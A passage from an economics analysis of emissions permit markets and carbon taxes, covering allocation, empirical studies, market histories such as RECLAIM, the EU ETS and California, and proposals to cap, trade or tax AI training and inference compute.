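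Trading costs only slightly weaken the independence property if they are proportional to the number of permits traded. Suppose both sides of the market are competitive and a broker charges $4 per permit traded. If one side starts with all 60 permits, the other buys until it has 29, instead of the 30 it would have without the fee. It also ends up with 29 if it starts with 10 or 20. The fee wastes some money, but final use hardly depends on the first allocation. *Coase and Cap-and-Trade* (Zaklan 2021) cites an estimate that trading costs in the European carbon market may be roughly €0.50 to €1.50 per permit.

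A fixed trading cost is worse, especially for small firms. Take a workshop with demand of 100 − 20x, which would use three permits at a price of $40. With two permits, it would gain $10 by buying a third, and with four, it would gain $10 by selling one. If registering, finding a broker and getting the manager's approval cost more than $10, the workshop won't trade and will use however many permits it was given.

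Some firms may also fail to trade when it would pay them to. Managers may see a free permit as something to use up and a permit they have to buy as an expense to avoid, though both have the same market price. Zaklan cites research by Venmans, who found that Belgian industrial firms invested more in cutting emissions when they had too few free permits to cover their emissions than when they had more than enough. This finding is hard to reconcile with the case of the canneries above. A public utility that passes all its costs on to customers might have little interest in selling permits, because the customers would get the money.

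### When next year's permits depend on this year's output

So far, a firm's free permits have been a gift that doesn't depend on what it does. Under updated free allocation, the number of permits depends on the firm's recent output or use. The firm can then get more permits by producing or using more, so the permits subsidize that activity.

Suppose a firm receives half a permit next year for each unit it uses this year. At a permit price of $40, using a unit costs $40 now but earns the firm half a permit worth $20 next year, so the net cost is $20, ignoring interest. If all firms get this deal and the cap stays at 60, they bid the permit price up to $80, which brings the net cost back to $40. They use the same units as before, but a regulator that watched only the permit price might conclude that demand had risen by $40.

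If only one of the two sides gets the deal, the misallocation wastes about $89. The favoured side uses about 37 units, the last of which are worth only $27 to it, while the other side uses about 23 and permits trade at $53.

A regulator might still want the subsidy because of leakage, where activity moves to places the rule doesn't cover. Suppose that when the permit price leads a country's steelworks to cut production, half of the lost production moves abroad and does the same harm there. Each unit of emissions saved at home by making less steel then prevents $20 of harm instead of $40. So the right charge on production is $20 a unit, which is the net amount a steelworks pays if it gets half a permit back.

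A steelworks that installs cleaner equipment doesn't drive any production abroad, so it should still save the full $40 for each tonne of carbon dioxide it cuts. Its free permits should therefore depend on how much steel it makes, not on how much it emits. For example, a steelworks might emit two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and receive one free permit per tonne of steel. Making another tonne of steel then requires $80 worth of permits, but the firm gets a $40 permit free. If it halves its emissions per tonne of steel, it saves $40 per tonne of steel, the same as it would without free permits.

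The European Union still gives away close to half of its permits to limit leakage, according to Zaklan. The right number of free permits depends on how much production would otherwise move abroad, and the firms that know most about this have reason to exaggerate. If free permits make steel cheaper, builders also have less reason to use other materials. A formula for sharing out compute permits would face the same problem if it counted recent use.

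Europe allocates many of these free permits by product benchmarks, which reward plants that are cleaner than others making the same product. In a job-market paper, Marchioro finds that these benchmarks explain why some plants left the European market or shut down. These plants were further behind the cleanest producers in their group. An unconditional gift of permits couldn't have kept them open, because the owners could have closed them and sold the permits. So if smaller allocations drove the closures, either the owners had been keeping the plants open to receive free permits or they were short of cash. Marchioro also finds, more tentatively, that emissions later became more concentrated in the sectors most exposed to cuts in free permits, which could make market power more of a problem.

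### Testing the property on real firms

Firms with more free permits tend to emit more, but regulators usually hand out permits according to past emissions. A large refinery would get more permits than a small one and also emit more, even if the permits had no effect on its emissions. A proper test would compare similar firms that received different numbers of permits for reasons unrelated to their emissions.

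In an early study cited by Zaklan, Reguant and Ellerman (2008) modelled short-run electricity production in Spain, using differences in plants' free permits created by the country's allocation formula. They did not find that plants ran more because they had more free permits.

Research on RECLAIM, a Southern California market for pollutants including nitrogen oxides, shows how much the method matters. In *The Effect of Pollution Permit Allocations on Firm-Level Emissions*, Fowlie and Perloff (2004) found that a firm's allocation affected its emissions, and more so where trading costs were high. They reversed this conclusion in *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs* (Fowlie and Perloff, 2013), which used something close to an experiment. The regulator had randomly assigned firms to one of two permit cycles that began six months apart. Allocations shrank each year, so firms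 on the later cycle still had the previous year's larger allocation during the first half of each year.

J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports in its summary *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs in the United States* that this gave them an average of 15 per cent more permits than the other firms in those months. Fowlie and Perloff detected no difference in emissions, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect large enough to matter. J-PAL describes the result as support for the independence property but not proof.

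Zaklan (2023) studied power producers in the European Union. In 2013 most of them lost a large share of their free permits and had to buy permits instead, but an exception let producers in eight countries keep many of theirs. The eight were mostly poorer countries that relied heavily on one fossil fuel or had weak connections to the European grid. Zaklan compared 304 firms that lost free permits with 81 covered by the exception, using data from 2009 to 2017.

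When Zaklan matched firms with similar past emissions, those that lost free permits cut their emissions by about 6 per cent relative to the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The estimate for the full sample was larger, about 10 to 14 per cent, which would contradict the independence property, but the two groups in that sample were different to begin with. The firms that lost free permits made up for them mainly by buying more, about 380,000 a year each on average.

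The smallest quarter of firms seemed to behave differently and cut their emissions by almost a fifth. This would be consistent with small firms finding trading too much trouble. But these firms produce less than 1 per cent of the sector's emissions, so even a large distortion among them would do little damage.

Zaklan concludes that the independence property holds for the sector as a whole, which is a bit stronger than the figures support. Given its standard error, the matched estimate is consistent with anything from a 17 per cent fall in emissions to an 8 per cent rise. The countries that kept free permits were supposed to modernise their power stations in return. If modernisation lowered emissions there, it could have hidden a similar fall among the firms that lost their free permits.

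Coiffard, Deperrois and colleagues (2024), in *Replication Study of "Coase and cap-and-trade" (Zaklan 2023)*, reproduced the results, found no errors and then varied the method. The main result mostly held, although firms that lost free permits emitted significantly less in 2014 and 2015 in the full sample. The result for small firms depended on how "small" was defined. It was no longer significant when the cut-off moved from the smallest 25 per cent to the smallest 20 or 30 per cent. Zaklan had also used separate size limits for the two groups, about 41,000 tonnes a year for one and 215,000 for the other. With a single limit of 55,000 tonnes, the estimate changed sign and was not significant.

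Coiffard and colleagues also found that only about a fifth of the firms that had supposedly lost their free permits received none, because many still got some for producing heat. When they reclassified firms by the free permits they actually received, the firms that lost more usually emitted more than the others, the opposite of what a critic of the independence property would expect. They could not explain this result. It may be partly an artefact, because some of their definitions divide a firm's free permits by its emissions, so a firm that emitted more for any reason would appear to have lost more. But the result also appeared in one version that used only the fall in the number of permits.

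A newer study by Griebenow, Krüger and Neugart compares European electricity producers with plants that kept their free permits. The producers held about 425,000 fewer permits on average after the change, but their emissions did not change, which again fits the independence property. Unlike Zaklan, Griebenow and colleagues find no change in purchases. They think the producers had previously received more permits than they needed. If so, the loss of free permits was a weak test, because firms could cover some of the loss from their surplus instead of buying more.

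On this evidence, a regulator can be fairly confident that giving permits away for free does not seriously distort which firms end up using them, when the firms are large and experienced. There is much less evidence about small firms or markets with few traders.

### Auctions and what to do with the money

Even if the first allocation has no effect on who uses the permits, it determines who gets their value, which is $2,400 a year in the running example. Without regulation, 100 units are worth $5,000 to firms. A cap of 60 reduces this to $4,200, and if the firms have to buy the permits at auction, they are left with $1,800. So they lose $800 a year if they get the permits free and $3,200 if they have to buy them, which is why they lobby so hard for free permits.

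Free permits can easily overcompensate firms that can raise their prices, even if, as supporters argue, existing firms deserve compensation because they invested under the old rules. If running a power station for another hour uses a permit worth $40, the owner will want at least $40 more for the electricity, even if the permit was free. When competitors face the same cost, the price of electricity rises and customers pay for permits that the owner got for nothing. A government that wants to protect poor households from higher bills would do better to auction the permits and send those households the money.

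The main efficiency argument for auctions is that governments can use the revenue to cut other taxes. Taxes on wages and profits discourage work and investment. Suppose raising another dollar through these taxes costs the economy 25 cents in lost activity, on top of the dollar itself. Using $2,400 of auction revenue to cut them would save $600 a year. In the earlier examples, choosing correctly between a tax and a cap was worth $37.50 a year when marginal harm rose gently and $150 when it rose steeply. Who receives the permits could therefore matter more than whether the government uses permits or a tax, even if every firm trades perfectly.

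Some of this saving only makes up for damage that the policy itself does. A permit price makes goods more expensive, so wages buy less and people have slightly less reason to work, just as if the government had raised income tax. Free permits have the same effect but raise no revenue to offset it. An auction therefore still has a $600 advantage over free permits, but not all of that $600 is a gain from regulating the activity.

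The advantage also depends on what the government does with the money. It might spend the revenue on something worth less than tax cuts. It might also give every citizen an equal share, which doesn't reduce other taxes but may be fairer.

None of this favors either permits or a tax. A tax raises revenue too, and a government can imitate free permits by exempting a fixed number of units for each firm and paying any firm that uses fewer. The exemption has to be fixed because one that grows with output would subsidize output, as updated free allocation does.

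### When the highest bidder isn't the one who needs it most

The amount a household would pay for a unit depends on its wealth as well as its need. In *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity* (1974, final version 1977), Weitzman therefore asked whether a scarce good meets people's needs better if the government sells it at the market price or gives everyone an equal ration.

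In his model, people differ in how much they need the good and in how much an extra dollar means to them, which is less if they are rich. He assumes that the two are unrelated. A person's demand is

x = A − Bλp + ε,

where *p* is the price, *ε* is the person's need compared with the average, and *λ* is the value to them of an extra dollar, which averages 1. *A* and *B* are the same for everyone. The advantage of the market over equal rations is

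**δ = (V[ε] − B²p²V[λ]) / 2B,**

where V stands for the variance. The market does better if needs vary a lot, because people who need more of the good buy more of it. Equal rations do better if wealth varies a lot, because in a market the rich buy most of the good whether they need it or not.

Suppose there are 60 units of heating fuel per person, A is 100, B is 1 and the price is $40. Half of the rich and half of the poor live in draughty houses and need ten units more than average, while the others need ten fewer. The table shows how much each group buys, first when wealth is fairly equal (λ is 0.9 for the rich and 1.1 for the poor) and then when it is very unequal (0.5 and 1.5).

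| | Fairly equal wealth | Very unequal wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, draughty house | 74 | 90 |
| Rich, warm house | 54 | 70 |
| Poor, draughty house | 66 | 50 |
| Poor, warm house | 46 | 30 |
| Advantage of the market per person | $42 | −$150 |

When wealth is fairly equal, poor people in draughty houses buy more fuel than rich people in warm ones. When it is very unequal, they buy less, and equal rations of 60 units would meet needs better. (The last row measures benefits in dollars to a person of average wealth.)

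A government can't observe need directly, but Weitzman shows how it might estimate whether the market would do better. By this test, the market does better if the variance in demand among people with the same income is more than half the variance in the whole population.

The formula measures only how well the market distributes the good itself. Weitzman warns that where the revenue goes might matter most, since it could go to flood victims or to an oil billionaire. He also thinks a society may reasonably care how it distributes certain goods, such as basic food, medical care and legal aid, regardless of how it distributes everything else.

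Firms don't have needs in this sense, and their bids for permits mostly reflect expected profits, which depend on what customers can pay. A company that flies private jets may outbid a bus company that serves poor villages, even if the villagers would suffer far more from losing their buses than the jet passengers would from flying less. A permit market minimises the cost of meeting the cap only if a dollar counts equally whoever it belongs to.

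Giving everyone an equal number of tradable permits makes the poor richer, but if the independence property holds, the fuel still ends up in roughly the same houses as it would in an ordinary market. Weitzman agrees that people are better off by their own judgement if they may sell their rations, because nobody has to sell. A poor family in a draughty house might prefer the cash. If the government wants to keep that family warm, it has to forbid them to sell or give them enough money that they no longer want to.

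## What happened when permit markets met unexpected demand

Large permit markets have existed since the mid-1990s, and most have had a shock that the regulator did not foresee. In theory, a surprise in demand under a fixed cap changes the permit price but not total emissions. In practice, prices moved much further than regulators had expected, usually downwards, and regulators eventually changed the cap or the rules around it. How far the price moved depended heavily on whether firms could save permits for later years and whether the price had a floor or a ceiling.

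### Sulphur dioxide: cuts that cost less than expected

A 1990 American law capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations to reduce acid rain. The permit market opened in 1995 for the dirtiest plants and in 2000 for most others. Forecasters had generally expected a one-ton permit to cost several hundred dollars, but by early 1996 it cost less than $70.

Much of the surprise came from the railways, which Congress had deregulated in 1980. Freight became so much cheaper that Midwestern power stations could afford low-sulphur coal from Wyoming. When the cap took effect, demand for permits was already lower than the regulator thought. In *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) count this unplanned effect of deregulation as a substantial source of the programme's low cost.

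In 1995 the plants in the market had permits for about 8.7 million tons and emitted about 5.3 million. The price stayed above zero despite this surplus because firms could bank their permits and knew the cap would tighten in 2000. Because of banking, emissions also fell early and could exceed the yearly allotment later.

If the government had instead charged firms the several hundred dollars a ton that it expected cuts to cost, they would have cut emissions much further, because cutting turned out to be cheap. In hindsight that would have been better, because the harm from each additional ton was well above the permit price, so the cap was too loose. Schmalensee and Stavins call it an irony that the government did the right thing for the wrong reason. The main benefit was that people breathed in fewer fine particles, and it was worth far more than the cuts cost.

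The Environmental Protection Agency tried to tighten the sulfur dioxide cap in 2005 by making power stations in eastern states give up more than one permit for each ton they emitted. Firms rushed to save permits, and the price briefly went above $1,000. A court struck the rule down in 2008, the agency's replacement restricted trade between states, and by 2012 the old permits were almost worthless. Power stations emitted about 5 million tons in 2010 under a cap of nearly 9 million. Most of the price changes in those last years therefore came from expectations about the law, and a regulator that treated them as evidence about demand would have been badly misled.

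### Los Angeles: a shortage with nothing saved

RECLAIM, the market in nitrogen oxides and sulphur oxides that opened around Los Angeles in 1994, is the clearest case of demand exceeding expectations. Its cap shrank every year but was generous at first, so permits were cheap and few firms bought equipment to cut emissions. During California's electricity crisis, wholesale power prices in the summer of 2000 were nearly 500 per cent higher than in the same months of 1998 or 1999, according to Joskow and Kahn (2001), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior In California's Wholesale Electricity Market*. Old gas-fired plants that normally stood idle for much of the year ran much more than usual, which used up permits.

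The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that power companies took two-thirds of the available permits. A permit to emit one ton of nitrogen oxides in 2000 sold for an average of about $4,300 in 1999 and about $45,000 in 2000. Wyman's slides on the episode list three missing things that might have reduced the harm: banked permits, a safety valve in the rules, and enough time to install new controls.

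The shortage also made the electricity crisis worse. At $45,000 a ton, a plant that emits two pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour needs $45 worth of permits for each megawatt-hour it sells. California's power exchange paid every seller the highest bid it accepted, so the cost of permits at a few old plants raised the price of all the power sold there. Wyman cites estimates that this added between $500 million and $2 billion to the cost of power that summer. Some companies may even have overpaid for permits willingly, because a high permit price justified higher bids for electricity from their other plants.

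The programme had a price trigger that required the regulator's executive officer to propose changes if the average price passed $15,000 a ton, according to the South Coast AQMD's *Report on Potential Backstop Measures to Stabilize NOx RECLAIM Trading Credits Prices* (2001). But the trigger released no extra permits. It led to a report in January 2001 and new rules in May, after the worst was over. The new rules took the large power stations out of the market, ordered them to install controls and charged them $15,000 for each ton above their allotment. This charge was in effect the fee that Roberts and Spence had proposed in 1976 for emissions without a permit. If it had been in place a year earlier, the price could not have reached $45,000. Emissions in 2000 exceeded the cap despite the high prices.

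*California RECLAIM's market failure* attributes the breakdown partly to events that nobody could have predicted, including manipulation by brokers, and partly to design flaws that the regulator might have foreseen. The design flaws matter more for anyone designing a new market, because a regulator can know that permits which expire within a year or so leave firms no reserve in an electricity crisis, even if it can't forecast the crisis itself. The market was not a failure over its whole life. Fowlie, Holland and Mansur (2011), in *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?*, compared RECLAIM plants with similar Californian plants under ordinary regulation and found that emissions fell about 20 per cent further on average at the RECLAIM plants.

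### The European Union: two collapses and a reserve

The European carbon market began in 2005 with a three-year trial period. National governments proposed how many permits their industries needed, and the industries lobbied for generous allocations. Nobody could check these figures because there were no reliable records of what each plant emitted. Traders expected a shortage, and by April 2006 a permit for one tonne of carbon dioxide cost about €30.

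Then several countries published 2005 emissions figures that were well below expectations. The price fell from €30 on 24 April to €11.50 on 2 May, IEMA reported in *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006). Most of the fall had happened before the full figures were accidentally released early, just before 15 May, though the wind industry's trade body, EWEA, blames that release in *Emissions trading scheme flawed allocation process exposed* (2007). The price recovered a little and then, as Hasselknippe described in *Phase II takes shape*, drifted towards zero. By the end of 2007 a permit cost a few cents.

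Ellerman and Buchner (2008), in *Over-allocation or abatement?*, found that the surplus behind this was small, with emissions in 2005 and 2006 only about 3 per cent below the number of permits. Even that gap does not prove that the cap was too loose, since firms facing a price of €20 or €30 had a good reason to cut. The small surplus drove the price down so far because firms could not carry permits into 2008. In the final months of such a period, firms can no longer cut the previous year's emissions, so the price goes either to zero or to whatever the penalty or ceiling allows. Permits for 2008 cost over €20 while permits for 2007 were nearly free. The American sulphur market had a far larger surplus in its first year, but those permits kept their value because they did not expire.

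For 2008–2012 the European Commission forced governments to accept lower caps and let firms bank permits for later periods. The financial crisis then cut industrial output, and emissions covered by the market fell by more than a tenth in 2009 alone. Subsidised wind and solar power and cheap foreign credits added to the surplus of permits, which reached about two billion by 2013, roughly a year's emissions. The price fell from above €20 in early 2011 to below €4 in 2013 (Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues, *Expecting the Unexpected*, 2019). Banking kept the price above zero, but it was still too low to give firms much reason to invest.

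The EU first responded by holding back 900 million permits from auctions between 2014 and 2016. Its lasting response was the Market Stability Reserve, which has operated since 2019. Each year the Commission counts the permits that firms hold but have not yet used. If the count is above 833 million, the Commission auctions fewer permits and puts those it withholds in the reserve. If the count is too low, it releases some from the reserve. The count for 2025 was 1,023 million, so the excess of 190 million will go into the reserve between September 2026 and August 2027, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* (2026).

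Since 2023, the EU has cancelled permits in the reserve above 400 million, more than three billion so far. The cap is therefore no longer a fixed total. If a factory closes and leaves its permits unused, the surplus grows, the Commission auctions fewer permits, and the EU may cancel some. Under a fixed cap, other firms would have used them all.

The reserve responds to the number of spare permits, not their price. Firms save permits when they expect scarcity later, so a large surplus may mean either that permits are too plentiful, as in 2013, or that firms expect them to become expensive. In late November 2026 a permit cost about €82, according to UDN's *英歐同意排放權交易系統接軌 彼此豁免碳關稅在望* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report, and the reserve was still withdrawing permits. A price floor and ceiling would have distinguished the two cases automatically.

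High energy costs have now shifted European politics towards keeping more permits available. In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop cancelling permits. On 20 October, governments and the European Parliament agreed instead to raise the limit from 400 million to 700 million. The Parliament approved this on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, as Adnkronos reported in *Ets, l'Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*. Governments still had to adopt it formally. A wider reform, covering how quickly the cap should fall and how long firms should receive free permits, was stuck in the Parliament's committees, according to *Reforma emisních povolenek se komplikuje* in the Czech newsletter Dekarbo update.

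The price of EU carbon permits fell 29 per cent in three months in early 2026, and the EU's financial markets regulator attributed the turbulence to differing expectations about future rules, as well as to energy costs and the state of the economy, as the Cyprus Mail reported in *Financial firms drive majority of EU carbon market activity in 2025* (2026). Because firms can bank permits for many years, the price depends partly on what traders expect politicians to do.

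### California: a price that hardly left the floor

California started its carbon market in 2013 with a price floor and a partial ceiling already in the rules. The state refused to sell permits at auction for less than $10.50, a minimum that rose each year by 5 per cent plus inflation. It also set aside about 122 million of the roughly 2,500 million permits for the eight years to 2020, to sell at $40, $45 and $50 if the price climbed that high.

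Borenstein and colleagues, three of whom had advised the state on the design, asked what a careful forecaster could have predicted about this market just before it opened. They began with the emissions that would have occurred without any climate policy beyond existing trends. Their model contains seven statewide figures for each year from 1990 to 2010:

- electricity generation apart from hydropower
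- miles driven
- emissions from industry and from burning natural gas outside power stations
- the size of the state's economy
- the price of petrol
- emissions per unit of electricity from fossil fuels
- emissions per mile driven

In the model, each figure depends on past values of the others and on random shocks of the size seen in the data. Across 1,000 simulations, total emissions over the eight years averaged 2,463 million tonnes, with a standard deviation of 183 million.

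Borenstein and colleagues subtracted from the emissions in each of these futures the cuts that would happen almost regardless of the permit price. California had separate rules on fuel economy and renewable electricity. Firms could also use credits for cuts made outside the market, and electricity importers could lower their reported emissions by swapping contracts so that the cleaner power went to California on paper. For each of these, they drew random values from a plausible range. The cuts totalled about 320 million tonnes on average.

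Last, they considered the response to the permit price itself. They estimated that a 10 per cent rise in the price of petrol or electricity cuts its use by 1 to 2 per cent, so raising the permit price from the floor to the ceiling would cut emissions by only about 35 million more tonnes over eight years. That is 1.4 per cent of expected emissions and less than a fifth of the standard deviation.

Because the response to price was so small and the range of possible demand was so wide, the price was unlikely to fall between the floor and the ceiling. The table shows where Borenstein and colleagues expected it to settle.

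| | At or near the floor | In between | In the reserve's price range, at the ceiling or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market as designed, 2013–2020 | 95% | 1% | 4% |
| Cap chosen to make a middling price as likely as possible | 50% | 8% | 42% |
| Same market without the other climate policies | 79% | 8% | 12% |
| Likely rules for the extension to 2030 | 46% | 20% | 34% |

The second row shows that no cap would have raised the chance of a middling price to even 10 per cent. So although the first row might only mean that California set its cap too high, that can't explain the general pattern.

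At first, the market behaved as predicted. In the 21 auctions through the end of 2017, the price averaged 67 cents above the floor, and in five the state could not sell all its permits. During 2016, firms traded permits among themselves for slightly less than the floor. California effectively had a low carbon tax that rose on schedule. Though low, its carbon price was the highest of any major permit market, almost certainly because of the floor.

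Prices later rose well above the floor, to about $42 at the February 2024 auction, before returning to it in May 2025. A few years of middling prices are weaker evidence against the forecast than they seem, because its probabilities describe where the price ends up once firms know how many permits they needed. Until then, the price is roughly an average of the possible final prices, so if the floor and the ceiling are equally likely, permits trade about halfway between them.

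These estimates also show the size of the trade-off between a tax and a cap. If baseline emissions are one standard deviation higher than expected, total emissions under a tax are about 7 per cent too high. Under a rigid cap, the price must rise until firms and drivers cut the extra 183 million tonnes. If their response stays proportional, the price rises by about five times the distance from the floor to the ceiling, or well over $100 a tonne. Borenstein and colleagues do not say which error is worse, since that depends on the harm. They stress that extreme prices do not stop a permit market from working but tempt politicians to intervene.

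### Carbon taxes and the totals that followed

British Columbia introduced a tax on fossil fuels in July 2008, at 10 Canadian dollars a tonne of carbon dioxide, and raised it by $5 a year to $30 in 2012. The province expected the tax alone to lower emissions in 2020 by up to 3 million tonnes, or slightly under 5 per cent. With other policies, it aimed to cut emissions that year to a third below their 2007 level.

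*British Columbia's revenue-neutral carbon tax* (Murray and Rivers, 2015) reviewed the early studies and concluded that the tax had reduced emissions by 5 to 15 per cent below what they would have been without it. The tax therefore worked at least as well as the government had predicted. But the province's population and economy grew, and its total emissions in 2019 were no lower than in 2007. In Europe, by contrast, an unexpected change in demand changed the permit price.

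Baumol and Oates assumed that a government in this position would raise the rate. British Columbia instead froze it at $30 from 2012 to 2018, even as the 2020 target became unattainable. It then raised the tax in steps to $80 by 2024, mostly to keep up with a national minimum price, and abolished it for consumers in April 2025. Firms had a predictable tax to plan around for about a decade.

Switzerland's tax on heating fuels began in 2008 at 12 francs a tonne, under rules that set emissions targets for particular years and the tax increase that would follow if the country missed them. Repeated misses raised the rate to 36 francs in 2010, 60 in 2014, 84 in 2016, 96 in 2018 and 120 in 2022. The last increase came because emissions from these fuels in 2020 were 31 per cent below their 1990 level instead of 33 per cent. This is close to the self-adjusting tax described earlier, and it ran for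 over a decade without a new vote on each increase. The rate stopped at 120 francs because that was the legal maximum. In 2021, voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised the maximum to 210.

*Carbon Taxes and CO₂ Emissions* (Andersson 2019) found that Swedish drivers responded about three times as strongly to the carbon tax on petrol as to an equal change in the petrol price, perhaps because they expected the tax to last. If Californians responded to permit prices in the same way, raising the price from the floor to the ceiling would cut emissions by about 106 million tonnes instead of 35 million. That difference is large for climate policy but still well short of one standard deviation.

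### Loose caps, other policies and slow revision

Several of the crashes in permit prices began with a decision to issue too many permits. According to EWEA, the European Commission's position was that it had to give way to heavy lobbying to get the market started. The surplus after 2008 was also partly foreseeable. Borenstein and colleagues cite a study from 2006, before the financial crisis, that compared the planned European cap with 24 projections and found a significant chance that emissions would fall below it without any effort to reduce them. Lobbyists can weaken a tax just as much, but the result is a rate that starts too low or stops rising, which is less noticeable than a price crash.

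Other climate policies distort the comparison too. California's planners expected 63 per cent of their emissions cuts to come from rules on sources such as cars and power stations. Those rules made firms' demand for permits lower and less responsive to the price. When Borenstein and colleagues left the rules out of their calculation, the price was still at the floor in 79 per cent of cases, so the rules explain only part of the result. Once the price is at a floor, such rules also reduce total emissions, at least until the state sells the leftover permits.

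Nobody can observe the same industry in the same years under a tax alone and under a cap alone, so we can't tell from these histories what the other policy would have achieved. Britain charges its fossil-fuel power stations £18 a tonne on top of the permits they need, as UDN notes, but the effects of the two are hard to separate because they apply together. The histories also provide little evidence of how the harm from one more ton changes as emissions rise. The permit price in Los Angeles reached $45,000 because electricity was so valuable that summer, but whether the cap was a mistake depends on how much another ton of nitrogen oxides harmed people's lungs.

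The histories are more informative about how long governments take to correct a mistake. Los Angeles took about a year, under intense pressure from power companies. The EU took six years from the financial crisis to hold back its first permits and eleven to set up a permanent mechanism. British Columbia did not change its tax for six years. The quickest corrections came from rules written in advance. California's price floor applied at every auction, and the Swiss rules adjusted the tax every two to four years. Weitzman's cycle of five to ten years between revisions is about right for a government that has to pass a new law.

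## Proposals to tax, cap or trade compute

By early December 2026, no government seems to have introduced a tax on training compute or a market in compute permits, so there is no record to study like those of the emissions markets in Los Angeles and the European Union. There are many proposals to tax AI in some form, and two surveys of them came out in October, Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026) and Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026). Ramzanali's list ranges from a fee on the water that data centres use to a wealth tax. None of the 34 would tax training compute directly, but some would do so indirectly, such as taxes on cloud computing, computer equipment and data-centre electricity.

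People who want to tax or limit compute usually want to reduce the danger from very capable models, reduce electricity use, raise money, or slow the replacement of workers. A policy that suits one aim may do nothing for another. For example, a chatbot that answers billions of questions uses a lot of electricity without becoming more dangerous, while a company could train a dangerous model and never sell access to it.

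### Tradable permits for large training runs

The proposal closest to a carbon market comes from Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, which the World Economic Forum published in February 2026. To limit danger, he proposes that a regulator decide which training runs are high-stakes, based on their compute and other signs of capability, and cap the total compute for those runs in each period. Developers would need permits for that compute and could trade them. Auditors would check runs at random, and penalties would escalate. Auctioning the permits would raise money for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them.

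Christoph adds a risk multiplier. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and a developer with strong ones would need fewer permits for the same compute. He gives no figures, but suppose permits trade at $40, as in the running example, and a developer plans to use 30 units. With a multiplier of 1, it needs 30 permits. If better safeguards lower the multiplier to 0.8, it needs 24 and saves $240, so it would pay up to that much for those safeguards.

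With the multiplier, the cap no longer fixes the amount of compute. If every developer got its multiplier down to 0.8, 60 permits would cover 75 units. That is reasonable if the safeguards reduce the harm from each unit by a fifth, but if the evaluators are too generous, total harm goes up.

As with the power-station scrubber, the reward for safety work would depend on the permit price. The same safeguards would save $300 if permits traded at $50, but almost nothing if the price fell to a few cents. Under a tax of $40 a unit with the same multiplier, they would always save $240. A price floor would solve most of this problem, but Christoph doesn't mention one.

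He admits that compute is not itself a harm, that developers might split training runs to stay below the threshold, and that governments might misuse the monitoring. He still thinks imperfect pricing is better than none, and points out that Europe's emissions market recovered after regulators tightened a cap that had been too loose. But that recovery took many years, and AI developers may keep advancing in the meantime.

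### Tradable permits for running models

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable permits for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' questions. The aim is to reduce electricity use and help smaller companies compete. Bornstein and Bedi exempt training because they think a cap on it would be unrealistic and bad for research, so their scheme does little about the danger from new models.

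Inference is large enough to be worth regulating. They estimate that OpenAI handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day. Answering them takes roughly 10²⁷ operations a year, about as many as training one of the largest models. It uses about 850,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, which produces about 350 tons of carbon dioxide at average American emission rates.

Under their scheme, each company gets free permits according to the formula

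permits = output × benchmark × assistance factor.

European steelworks get free permits in a similar way, with output measured in tonnes of steel. For AI, Bornstein and Bedi measure output in operations and define the benchmark as an amount of electricity per operation. A company that uses less electricity per operation than the benchmark can sell its leftover permits. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the regulator can raise it for companies that use clean power or lower it for those that have broken the rules.

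They use a simple model to show that the scheme reduces computing. A company that performs *x* operations loses 1/x^k because its model is imperfect, and pays *a* for each operation. It does best at

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

If each operation also requires a permit with a price of *b*, the best choice becomes

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

With k = 1 and a = 0.01, the company performs 10 operations without the scheme. A permit price of 0.01 reduces this to 7.07.

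This is correct, but a tax of 0.01 per operation would have the same effect. The model also takes the permit price as given. If all companies were identical and each received 10 permits, none would need to buy any, so the price would be zero and each company would still perform 10 operations. Bornstein and Bedi point out that a company with enough permits can end up better off than before by selling some, but not every company can be a seller.

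A bigger problem is that the proof treats a company's number of permits as fixed, although under the formula that number depends on how much computing the company does. This is updated free allocation, which usually subsidises whatever earns the permits. Suppose each company's permits for next year depend on its operations this year, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. A company exactly at the benchmark that performs one more operation needs a permit worth 0.01 now, but earns another for next year that is worth about 0.0095 today. The extra operation therefore costs it less than 0.0005 in permits, so it hardly cuts back.

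The table shows the same calculation for three companies, leaving out any difference in their electricity bills.

| Electricity per operation | Operations without the scheme | With a fixed number of permits | With permits based on this year's operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% above the benchmark | 10 | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| At the benchmark | 10 | 7.1 | 9.8 |
| 20% below the benchmark | 10 | 7.5 | 10.9 |

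The most efficient company computes more than it would without any scheme, because each operation earns it more permits than it uses. In a growing industry, permits based on last year's use would run short and their price would rise. But the price would have to be 21 times as high, at 0.21, to bring the middle company back down to 7.07 operations. If the regulator counted current operations instead of last year's, no price would be high enough, because every operation would earn its own permit.

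Despite its name, the scheme is closer to an efficiency standard than to a cap. If chips become twice as efficient and companies perform three times as many operations, electricity use rises by half. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall over time and reduce total operations, but a falling benchmark need not do so, because companies will also need less electricity for each operation.

The formula even discourages one kind of efficiency, because a company that found a way to answer each question with half as many operations would get half as many permits in later years. Yet the proposal's main example of what the right incentives can achieve is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that used better algorithms to match leading models with a fraction of the compute. Measuring output in answers would avoid this problem, but the regulator would then have to decide what counts as an answer.

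### Taxes on tokens, computing time and electricity

Most of the tax proposals are about electricity, revenue or jobs. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) compares several things a government could tax, including tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers.

| Tax on | What it covers | How companies might avoid it |
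|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold to customers | Customers' use of models, but not the developer's own training | Build models in-house |
| Purchases of computing time | Training and use on rented machines | Own the data centre |
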